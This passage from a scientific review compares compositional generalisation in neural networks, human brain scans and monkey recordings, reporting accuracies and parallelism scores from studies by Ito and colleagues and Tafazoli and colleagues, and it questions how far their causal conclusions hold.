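This raised accuracy on unseen tasks from 39% to 60% with arbitrary task vectors. These vectors contain no information about how the tasks are related, so the networks must have learned to respond to them in a partly additive way. Sums of instruction vectors worked much better. These interventions change the network's input, not its internal activity, but they show that codes learned in familiar tasks can make a network perform a new task without further training.

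Such codes may work only in the network that learned them. Researchers had one network infer the vector for a task from feedback, then copied that vector into a second network with the same design. The second network was 31% accurate with the copied vector and 93% accurate when it instead received the first network's description of the task in words.

### People and networks on the same rules

Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, gave people and networks the same set of tasks. Each task combined one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four motor rules, for a total of 64 combinations. For instance, a person might have to decide whether two stimuli were both red and answer with a particular finger.

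People practised four combinations and then tried the rest in a brain scanner. They were 84.2% accurate on new combinations and 87.7% accurate on practised ones; guessing would give 25%. They did slightly better on new combinations that shared two rules with a practised one (84.9%) than on those that shared only one (83.5%).

The scans showed parallel changes in activity for each type of rule, mostly in different regions. In regions with a significant result, the average parallelism score was 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. These scores are well below one, although noise in the scans would lower them. Unlike most brain recordings, the scans include combinations that were new to the participants, but they don't show that the parallel structure helped anyone answer correctly.

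Ito and colleagues first trained some of their small feedforward networks on single rules, such as identifying which finger a motor rule refers to, or on pairs of rules.

| Earlier training | Accuracy before any three-rule tasks | Accuracy on new combinations after practising four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 29% |
| Single rules | 32% | 58% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% | 87% |
| Both | 92% | |

The choice of training combinations may partly explain the failure in the first row. Each of the 12 rules appears in only one of the four practised combinations. Such a disconnected training set can leave the answers to new combinations undetermined. A network with no earlier training that practised 60 combinations was 96% accurate on the other four, though it needed about four times as many examples as the network with both kinds of earlier training.

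During that earlier training, the parallelism score and accuracy on the full tasks rose together (r = 0.88). Ito and colleagues conclude that the parallel structure directly helped the networks generalise, but any two quantities that improve during training will correlate. Their comparison between networks also counts against so close a link, because adding single rules to training on pairs raised accuracy from 71% to 92% without significantly increasing the parallelism score.

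### Monkeys that reuse neural subspaces

In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded individual neurons in two monkeys that switched between three tasks. The monkeys judged either the shape or the colour of a picture and answered by looking towards one end of a diagonal line.

| | Answer on line 1 | Answer on line 2 |
|---|---|---|
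| **Judge shape** | S1 | not trained |
| **Judge colour** | C1 | C2 |

C1 combines the judgement from C2 with the line from S1. A decoder trained to read colour from the lateral prefrontal cortex during C2 also worked during C1, although the two tasks required different eye movements. A decoder trained to read the direction of the answer during S1 also worked during C1. Other brain regions shared the colour code less or not at all.

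On individual trials, the colour signal also predicted the answer signal that followed, along line 1 in C1 and line 2 in C2. The monkeys therefore seem to reuse one representation of colour and route it to different responses.

However, colour and eye movements are inputs and outputs rather than operations, so the nearest thing to a latent code for an operation in this study is a signal for the current task. A flashing screen marked each change of task but did not show which task came next, so the monkeys had to work that out from rewards. Tafazoli and colleagues could partly decode the monkeys' belief about the task before each picture appeared. As the monkeys discovered that C1 had replaced S1, the accuracy of the shared colour decoder rose from 64% to 69%, while that of a shape decoder fell from 53% to 49%, about chance. Colour was also easier to decode when the task signal was stronger.

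This resembles the division between task inference and task execution, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers did not alter the task signal to see whether the routing changed, which is possible in an artificial network.

The monkeys also already knew all the tasks. They had trained for 36 and 60 months, and recording began only once they could switch between tasks reliably. They learned S1 first, then C2, then C1, so their first attempts at C1 would have been the natural time to look for generalisation. Even then, they could not have known from the two earlier tasks which colour went with which end of line 1. Kimmel, Stachenfeld and colleagues note in *Neural representations supporting generalization under continual learning* that researchers typically make such recordings after learning has finished, so the recordings can show the resulting structure but not how it developed.
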